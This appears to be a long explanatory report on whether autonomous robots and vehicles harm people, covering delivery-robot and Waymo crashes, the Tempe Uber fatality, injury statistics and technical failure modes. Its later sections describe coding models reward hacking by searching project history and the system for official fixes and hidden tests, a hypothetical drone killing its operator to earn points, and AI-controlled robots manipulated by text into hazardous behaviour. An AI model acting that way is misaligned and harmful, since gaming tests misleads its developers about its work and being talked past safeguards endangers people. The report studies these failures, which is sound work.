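Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of autonomy contributing to harm. The robot entered the road without needing a person's approval. Starship's staff can take over when a robot needs help, but they do not watch constantly. Someone checking each crossing through the robot's cameras might have seen the red light, but could also have missed it in the dark.

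According to Starship, though, autonomy had little to do with the "escape", because human staff were responsible for moving the robot after the crash. People may therefore have controlled the part of the story that sounded most like a machine with a will of its own. Starship has an obvious interest in this version, and Novikov said it was up to the police to establish why the robot drove away.

### Four recurring errors

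The most common error is describing a control fault with a verb that implies intent. Novikov hedged when he used the word "fled", and Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026) kept the hedge when it quoted him. But after an earlier collision in Tallinn in 2020, Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?* claimed in its headline that a courier robot had tried to ram a bus. The robot had been waiting at a corner, then drove into the wheel of a bus that was already turning. The collision left scratches and injured nobody.

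The verb used to describe an incident can be almost arbitrary. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. One summary, *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), says the first H1 "unexpectedly attacked an engineer" but attributes the incident to a malfunction in the robot's "auto-correction system". Another, *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), says only that the second H1 "malfunctioned". The verb matters in practice because "attacked" leads people to look for a motive, when a balance fault requires checking the tether and the software.

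Another error is to report a hypothetical as an event. The Air Force story is the obvious example. The Kargu-2 story is a milder one, in which a description of what a weapon could do was reported as what it did. Coverage of laboratory tests can make a related mistake when it presents an AI model's choices in an invented scenario as proof that the model is willing to kill.

People also call machines "autonomous" or "AI" when they only follow preset motions. A catalogue of AI incidents lists the Volkswagen death alongside incidents involving systems that make choices, although the robot was, as far as is known, an ordinary programmed industrial one. Including it may be sensible for studying robot safety in general, but counting the catalogue's entries as evidence about autonomy is misleading.

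Finally, people treat one case as if it were a rate. After the Tallinn crash, Aaviksoo said the company's robots had made 11 million deliveries, travelled 24 million km and passed that junction more than 4,000 times. The first two figures make the crash look extremely rare. The third is less reassuring, because a person who crossed the same road twice a day would reach 4,000 crossings in about five and a half years, and most people would expect to do so without causing a bus crash. However, people are looking at this junction only because a crash happened there, which makes it look worse than a typical one.

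None of these figures yields a reliable injury rate. Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR that it had no record of earlier delivery robot accidents with human casualties, but that some might have gone unreported. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down and kept ramming her. Individual incidents, including a Waymo car's collision with a child, can't establish a rate either.

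### How the corrections travelled

Vice published the Air Force story on the evening of 1 June 2023 and corrected it over roughly half a day. The article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4. At 8:37 p.m. Vice put quotation marks around "kills" to make clear that no real person had died. It added the Air Force's denial at 12:55 a.m. the next day and Hamilton's retraction at 7:30 a.m.

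The correction still did not reach much of the audience. On 2 June the website of Serbia's public broadcaster reported the killing as having happened in a simulation, and SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023) found that many media outlets in the region never passed on Hamilton's clarification. Dunya News' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* found people sharing Vice's original headline after the clarifications, with comments such as "Literally, Skynet". A few weeks later the military news site Sandboxx judged that the correction had gone "largely ignored". It is plausible that the false version reached more people than the corrected one, but nobody seems to have measured this. The web addresses of the articles in Vice and The War Zone still contain the original claim.

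Starship disputed the "fled" story from Tallinn within the week, and some later reports, such as El Cronista's, gave both versions, but others did not. On 2 November the Russian-language *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026) still had "fled" in its headline and left out the ten minutes at the kerb. On 6 November Wilkins wrote that the robot had reportedly continued on its delivery route, and gave the number of injured as "at least nine" instead of the earlier "up to nine". Wilkins did include Starship's explanation of the misread signal.

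News outlets explained the H1 incident with increasing certainty as the story spread. New Atlas presented the head tether as a possible cause, which a YouTube channel had suggested and Unitree had not confirmed. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* attributed the incident to "software and design oversight", citing engineers and robotics experts. By October 2026, the Romanian site DCNews was attributing the tether explanation to Unitree itself, in an article that also discussed the Tallinn crash and the H1 video together and asked whether the humanoid had attempted an "escape". Unitree may have commented in the meantime, but DCNews is a weak source for this. It says the video was two years old when it was about a year and a half old, and it describes a panicking public, whereas Heise describes a factory test.

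### When "just a glitch" is also wrong

"Glitch", "malfunction" and "human error" are usually better descriptions than "attack", but they can make an accident sound like bad luck or one person's slip when somebody made a poor design decision.

The darkness and illuminated advertisements involved in the Tallinn crash are ordinary in a city in late October, although Aaviksoo said of the crash that "exceptional situations do happen". A robot that crosses roads by itself has to cope with such conditions. Its designers could, for example, require it to wait or call for help when it can't identify a signal with confidence. Starship also chose how closely to supervise its robots. Aaviksoo told ERR that constant monitoring was neither physically possible nor "economically sustainable" with several thousand of them around the world. That may be a reasonable trade-off, but it was the company's decision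 and it affected people on a bus.

The word "fled" also raised the fair question of whether Starship should have notified the emergency services. Estonian rules require a robot's operator to do so if a crash injures someone and the operator can recognise this, for instance through a camera. Starship took the bus's departure as a sign that all was well. Its staff may have had no way to see passengers who had fallen inside the bus. If so, Starship needs a better way to find out about injuries, whether or not anyone broke the law.

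The H1 incidents raise similar questions about design and supervision. Liv admitted that his team had run the wrong program for a robot with its feet off the ground, and ended his explanation with "Don't do that". This advice is useful, but it only works if whoever is running the test remembers it. Software that prevents a balancing program from starting unless the robot is touching the floor would be more dependable, as would a rule that keeps people out of reach while the motors are on. Similar questions arose after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

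Volkswagen's own spokesman attributed the death to human error within days. Even if a worker did make a mistake, that would not explain why the robot could move with enough force to kill while someone was inside its cage, or establish who was responsible for preventing that. German prosecutors were considering whether to bring charges, and against whom.

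## Do more autonomous robots and vehicles injure more people?

Factory injury records can't show whether autonomous robots are more dangerous than other robots, because nobody has counted the hours people spend near each kind. Road records are much more useful because Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, publishes its mileage. Its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the same cities. This is strong evidence that a highly autonomous machine can be safer than the people it replaces, but it comes mostly from one company and doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy.

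### Robots at work

The first recorded robot-related death in the US was in 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts struck and killed a worker at a car factory. The arm kept working, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes this case and analyses 41 later deaths, found by searching a federal census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "autonomous" and "driverless".

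Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41 deaths (83%). In 32 cases (78%), the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. This means only that the robot's motors were running, so the figure isn't evidence about autonomy. An arm repeating a preset movement counts, and most of the deaths appear to have involved traditional industrial robots of this sort.

The descriptions of 24 deaths (59%) mention maintenance, such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. In one 1984 case, a worker entered a die-casting robot's enclosure without shutting off the power, and the arm struck him. Cutting the power and locking the switch would prevent most accidents of this kind, no matter how the robot chooses its movements.

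Less severe injuries are more common, but records of them contain even less information about autonomy. Sanders and colleagues (2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that US employers must file. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) points out that this earlier study did not examine robot types or operating conditions in detail. It uses 1,076 injury claims, the largest collection so far, to try to fill this gap.

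Reviewers read a description of one to three sentences for each claim. They classified 34 claims (3.2%) as involving an "autonomous/automatic" robot and 815 (76%) as involving a robot that worked with people. They could not classify the other 227 (21%). If all of these involved autonomous or automatic robots, the 3.2% share would rise to 24%. The category also combines autonomy with automation, so it could include both a vehicle that plans its own route and an arm that repeats one weld.

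Many of the claims had little to do with anything a robot did. The robot had no power in 19% of the claims. About a fifth of all claims were for overexertion, such as from lifting robot parts, and another tenth were for falls, slips and trips.

Even if every robot were classified correctly, the share of injuries caused by autonomous robots would not show whether they are more dangerous, because that also depends on how much time people spend near them. Suppose the correct share is 3.2%. Autonomous robots would injure people at more than three times the rate of other robots if they accounted for 1% of the hours people spent near robots, but at less than a third of the rate if they accounted for 10%. The Ohio claims are consistent with either case. The finding that 83% of deaths involved stationary robots has the same problem, since factories had many more robot arms than mobile robots for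 most of the period.

Trends over time are a little more informative. Yearly robot-related injury claims in Ohio fell by 51% from 2001 to 2020. In Layne's data, deaths barely changed, from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the next 13. Annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so deaths per robot probably fell. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards helped, which seems plausible. Robots have also become more sophisticated, but neither study tracked their autonomy, and injuries could have fallen because fewer people worked beside them.

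### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Raw crash counts are just as misleading on roads. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with 186 more by early October 2026. But the company drove about 5 million driverless miles there in 2024 and about 62 million in the following 18 months. Reported crashes per million driverless miles fell from about 14 to fewer than 7. Part of this drop may come from a June 2025 federal rule change that let companies report fewer minor crashes, and some of the earlier crashes may have involved test drivers.

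Waymo compares its crash rate with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles. It calculates the human rate from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate to account for the roughly 32% that are not reported to police. Waymo's own crash counts come from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Both rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

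Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, used this approach in a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the largest reduction they found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly.

Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The company reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than expected from human drivers, a 95% reduction. The unrounded reduction is 94.8%, so the expected number must be about 58 (55 ÷ 0.948), and Waymo's cars must have had about 3. The table gives the expected and actual numbers for several outcomes, some calculated the same way.

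| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though three is a small number. A fleet that had 3 serious crashes could plausibly have a long-run average of up to about 9 over the same miles, which would still be 85% below 58. The count could rise somewhat because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. A bigger concern is that 58 may not be the right number to compare with.

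### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo has an interest in the result, though it lets anyone download its crash list and mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They read the report of every crash from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This matters because companies had to report almost any contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported.

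Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test or might have, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. It had 81% fewer injury crashes. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. They relied on Waymo for its mileage and crash descriptions, so the study's method is more independent than its data.

The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. These are different outcomes, but the human benchmarks also differ. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest is presumably because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs,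 while Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the busy streets its cars use.

Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but a benchmark that can change fivefold is somewhat suspect. A stricter test compares Waymo's own San Francisco rate, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, with the IIHS benchmark. This test is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo because it combines the company's fuller reporting with the lower human figure, yet Waymo's rate is still 47% lower. Waymo therefore shows a benefit under either benchmark, though its size depends heavily on which one is used.

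Driverless cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. About half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes involved an empty car. Jang found that 28% of fairly severe crashes across all US driverless operators injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

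Empty seats affect how many crashes cause injuries, but not how many crashes happen. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%, the same drop as for injury crashes. Empty seats can't explain the 93% reduction in injuries to pedestrians either. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk is itself a benefit, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic. At one-fifth of the human injury rate, robotaxis would have to drive five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to cancel the benefit.

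The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. It is the right benchmark for predicting what happens when a typical trip becomes driverless, but it is easy to beat. Nobody can calculate a reliable rate for sober, attentive drivers alone because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo offers a partial substitute by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent cars. Over 25 million driverless miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

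The most serious limitation of Waymo's figures is that they leave out freeways and cover only city streets that the company has chosen and mapped, in places without much snow. Its cars have had trouble on freeways. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that they had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. California has since barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*, and the company suspended freeway driving everywhere. Its safety record on city streets may well not carry over to freeways, where cars travel faster and mistakes are deadlier.

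### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison of deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of average driving would result in about 3.3 deaths.

A closer comparison uses the IIHS data, which record 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on comparable roads. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been in about 6 fatal crashes. This number is higher partly because it counts each vehicle in a fatal crash separately.

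The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. One was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo. In another, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo in 2025 and was thrown into the road. In the third, in Dallas in August 2026, another car hit a man, and CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) says the impact sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The Dallas crash falls outside the period of Waymo's data.

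That leaves 2 fatal crashes when about 6 would be expected. This is encouraging, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have 2 or fewer about 6% of the time. If Waymo's true rate is a third of the human one, it would need roughly 400 million miles to show the difference at the usual standard of evidence. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it could reach that total in early 2027.

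Until then, the serious-injury figures are the best guide to deaths. They would be misleading if driverless cars caused few serious injuries but an unusually large share of those were fatal. There is no clear sign of this, but a rare software fault that affected thousands of cars at once could cause it, and such a fault would be hard to predict from past averages.

### Other driverless fleets

Waymo's results can't be generalized to all driverless cars, because other companies have not published the mileage needed for the same comparison. The limited evidence suggests that results vary a lot between companies.

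Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped running driverless taxis in San Francisco in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in the city than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged Cruise's cars to be the likely or possible main contributor to 22% of the company's police-reportable driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, though these percentages are based on only 41 and 64 crashes.

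Neither company's cars had a human driver, so autonomy can't easily explain the difference between them. It seems more likely that Waymo's software was better or that the two companies drove under different conditions.

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, appear to have a much worse record. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles and calculated that this was four to eight times the human rate, depending on the benchmark. But Tesla must report crashes that most people would never mention to the police. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* describes one such crash, a 2 mph contact with an SUV, although it allegedly led to a hospital visit.

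At IIHS's rate for human drivers in Austin, people would have about 2.8 police-reported crashes over 800,000 miles. Tesla had about 3 if only 22% of its crashes were serious enough to report to the police, the share IIHS found for driverless and supervised test cars in earlier years. The true share is probably higher, because the reporting rules had become less demanding by the time Tesla launched. Its cars could be about as safe as human drivers or up to five times worse. Most of the miles were also driven with a safety monitor on board, so a bad result would be weak evidence of what happens when the human is removed.

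Jang gets around the missing mileage data by comparing the kinds of crashes driverless cars have instead of how often they crash. In fairly severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit them. For human drivers, the two were equally common. The pattern was similar with Waymo excluded, but few crashes remained and the estimate was very uncertain.

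This result may overstate the safety of driverless cars if they brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them. Jang found no sign of this, and IIHS estimated that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, though that difference could be due to chance. Still, rear-end collisions make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. Some of these may be unavoidable, since other drivers can hit a car while it waits at a light.

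### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger. The girl got out of a vehicle in a line of stopped traffic and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

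A remote assistance worker in Michigan called emergency services and then directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the collision.

Waymo presents the incident as evidence of the car's safety. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company said the car slowed to under 6 mph before impact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the faster impact could have injured her much more seriously. But both speeds come from Waymo, and the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't confirm either.

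Waymo's model also seems to begin too late. It compares reactions once a child has run out, and assumes that a human driver would also have been going 17 mph. NHTSA's notice mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, so a careful parent might have slowed to 10 mph before seeing anyone in the road. But many drivers would have been going faster than the car. The academic William Riggs says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much worse.

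Driverless cars can also make mistakes that most people would not. In San Francisco, a Waymo killed a cat that had been sitting under the car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside it, trying to coax the cat out. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. The NTSB has also announced an investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses in Austin. A fleet can have a low average injury rate and still have specific weaknesses like these, though they may be easier to fix in cars that share software than in millions of individual drivers.

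### Autonomy, competence and intent

The road data count against the claim that more autonomous machines have been more harmful in practice. Waymo's cars are far more autonomous than ordinary cars, yet they injure fewer people per mile on the streets they serve, even when compared with a benchmark that is unfavourable to Waymo. This shows that greater autonomy doesn't always come with more injuries, though one fleet can't establish a general rule. The factory data provide little evidence either way.

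It is harder to tell whether autonomy raises expected harm with all else held fixed. Replacing a human driver with Waymo's software removes a person who could have prevented a crash, but it also removes someone who might be drunk, tired or speeding, and adds sensors that cover every direction at once. The overall effect on city streets appears good. A car with the same software and an alert human ready to brake might be safer still, since test drivers have prevented some crashes.

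Waymo's published mileage covers only driverless trips, so outsiders can't use it to compare the same cars on the same routes with and without a supervisor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers. But companies tend to keep supervisors in the cars least ready to drive alone, so a simple comparison with driverless cars would make supervision look less useful than it is.

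Accident data can't show whether autonomy creates hostile aims, because they record injuries and not the reasons for a machine's movements. The coding system used for the Ohio claims has a category for violence, but it covers only injuries inflicted by people or animals. If a robot hit a worker on purpose, the claim would probably be coded as "contact with objects and equipment", just as it would be for an accidental collision.

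None of the crashes described here looks like a deliberate attack, which would probably have attracted attention. This is reassuring about Waymo's cars, but they are a weak test of whether autonomy by itself increases the risk of violence. Their software plans a few seconds of driving toward a destination that a passenger chose, and nothing suggests that it could plan to hurt someone or would gain anything by doing so. A machine with broader goals and the ability to reason about the people in its way could behave differently, and millions of safe taxi rides can't rule that out.

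## Which technical faults lead machines to hurt people?

A machine with no hostile aims can still injure someone if it misreads a scene, follows a badly written objective, hands control to a person who isn't ready, or obeys someone who wants to cause harm. Most of these faults can occur in machines with little autonomy, although autonomy often removes a person who might have caught them. Faults in the objective matter most for the question of violence, because they could lead the machine to use force against someone as a means to a harmless-sounding end. So far, the evidence for this comes mainly from simulations and software tasks.

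### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with software from Uber's self-driving division, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data, making it unusually clear how several faults combined.

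Driving software has to detect an object, classify it, predict where it will go and plan a path around it. A mistake at one step causes errors in the later ones. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. It was travelling at 44 mph and could have stopped in 2.1 seconds under full braking, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
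|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
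| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it had no record showing that she was walking steadily across the road. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new record, the software predicted the path of a vehicle or bicycle keeping to its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though the company trained its operators for this and they told investigators it happened routinely.

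Perception errors are most likely in conditions that designers didn't plan for or that the training data barely covered. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models for robots remain brittle in unfamiliar conditions and estimate their own uncertainty poorly. Catastrophic failures are also rare in real-world data, so systems have few examples of the most dangerous situations to learn from. The Tallinn delivery robot, which misread a traffic signal in the dark, may be another example.

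In Tempe, the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator during that second. By then it could not avoid the collision within the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

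By a rough calculation, braking at Uber's own limit from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph, with about a quarter of the energy. (This ignores a separate limit on how quickly the braking could build up.)

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research in the UK recreated the crash with a dummy and found that a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

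Automatic braking would therefore probably have saved her. Uber made the car more dangerous partly by restricting what it could do without a human.

### A handover with no time left

In an emergency, Uber relied mainly on the operator to take over. Such a handover fails if the person hasn't noticed the problem, doesn't understand it or has too little time to act. The alert in Tempe came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to react.

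The operator could have acted without an alert if she had been watching the road. But she spent 34% of her driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that point. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

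The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber. The company's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed video from the cameras pointed at them. It had also done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

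When Uber resumed testing nine months after the fatal crash, it had put a second person back in the car and added a camera that detects when the operator looks away. It had also left Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changes. In Uber's own simulation, the updated software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber could have made most of these ordinary engineering and management fixes before the crash.

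### When harm earns the highest score

A machine can perceive its surroundings perfectly and still hurt someone if its objective is misspecified. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score, called the reward.

Suppose a hospital robot earns 100 points for delivering medicine and loses 1 point per second and 20 points if it hits someone. A patient with a walking frame is blocking the corridor.

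| Action | Time taken | Points lost for time | Points lost for hitting someone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the patient to pass | 70 seconds | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Take another corridor | 65 seconds | 65 | 0 | 35 |
| Push the patient aside | 40 seconds | 40 | 20 | 40 |

The robot gets the highest reward for pushing the patient aside. It has no ill will, and nothing has malfunctioned. Better training would only make it find the harmful action more reliably.

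The designers could raise the penalty to 1,000 points, so that pushing would score −940. But suppose the robot can also squeeze past at speed, with a 1% chance of knocking the patient over. The expected score is then 50 (100 − 40 − 10), which is still higher than 35 for the other corridor. Without the penalty, the shortcut scores 25 points more than the other corridor, so the robot would take it at any risk below 2.5%. To keep the risk below 1 in 100,000, the designers would need a penalty of 2.5 million points.

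Researchers have published rewards for driverless cars that favor dangerous driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined rewards from published research and was able to evaluate nine. Seven of them gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway through its trip than to one that stayed parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds and still score higher than a parked car. These rewards came from academic papers, one of them about a racing game, so they are weak evidence about commercial cars.

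Knox and colleagues acknowledge a reason for mild penalties. A heavily penalised system may learn early in training that it is safest never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the system's driving improves.

The hospital example also shows how a machine could commit violence without anything like hostility. If the robot pushes the patient out of its way, it uses force against a person as a means to its goal, which counts as violence under the earlier test. If it knocks the patient over while squeezing past, the collision is a by-product of its plan and therefore an accident. The Air Force's imaginary drone committed violence in this sense, because it killed its operator in order to earn more points.

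A system can also earn its reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. In older experiments, agents sometimes moved in circles to keep collecting points for progress and never reached their destination.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a current example in AI models that write software. Developers train these models on problems from real software projects and reward them when their code passes a set of tests. If the answer is available somewhere, a model can earn the reward by finding it. Gui gave models unseen problems in an environment that contained no answers, and nearly all of the models still searched for them. They looked in the project's history for the official fix, then in the files underlying that history, then in the rest of the system for a newer copy of the project or hidden tests. Some models searched further than others, and they searched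 mostly on the hardest problems.

These searches endangered nobody, but the same fault could matter more in a machine that looks after people. A care robot rewarded for how rarely a patient presses the alarm button could learn to move it out of the patient's reach.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. The system becomes competent, but in new conditions it turns out to be pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend.

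*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the classic example, from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another game, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys kept collecting every key even when they needed only half.

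These experiments are several years old and used simple games, but the same fault could injure someone. A warehouse robot might be trained with a large penalty for hitting anyone, in a building where everyone wears an orange vest. The robot could learn to avoid orange vests instead of people. It would then pass every test in that building but drive into a visitor in a grey coat. Unlike the hospital robot's reward, this one is correct. The robot learns the wrong goal because avoiding vests and avoiding people earn the same reward during training.

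Gui's findings may partly fit this pattern too. Gui argues that the models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them, then kept searching where it could not succeed.

It would help if developers could predict these failures from how they trained a system. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates this with agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. That is a much broader test than a few hand-picked games, but simulated agents are still quite different from robots working around people.

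### Hijacking and misuse

A machine with no fault in its perception or objective can still hurt people if someone uses it to do so. For example, an attacker could hijack another person's machine. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) that attackers could tamper with a robot's training data, its sensor readings or its connection to the remote computers that run its AI.

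Robots that take instructions in ordinary language may also be vulnerable to attackers who talk them past their safeguards. Barez (2026) reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that he and his colleagues used text alone to manipulate several AI-controlled robots into hazardous behaviour, although the robots refused openly malicious commands.

A person who misuses a machine already controls it, so they don't need to break into it. Sinha and colleagues describe misuse ranging from users who test whether a robot will follow a mildly unsafe request to attackers who use it as a weapon.

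Neither hijacking nor misuse requires autonomy. An attacker could take over a remote-controlled crane, and a driver can run someone over in an ordinary car. But autonomous machines can take the place of people who would have refused or raised the alarm. Human approval helps defend against hijacking because the approver may notice strange commands, but it doesn't protect against misuse if the approver intends the harm.

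### Harm through conversation

Some of the most serious allegations about AI concern chatbots, which cannot physically hurt anyone. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that it acted as a "suicide coach". According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*, court records show that the chatbot presented itself as a friend who knew him better than his brother did. OpenAI denies responsibility, and says that Adam had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and that he broke its terms of use.

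The transcripts are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not of what Adam would have done without it. Some of ChatGPT's many users would harm themselves or others whatever it wrote, so a growing number of cases doesn't establish that it causes harm. Researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it, and to count anyone it helped.

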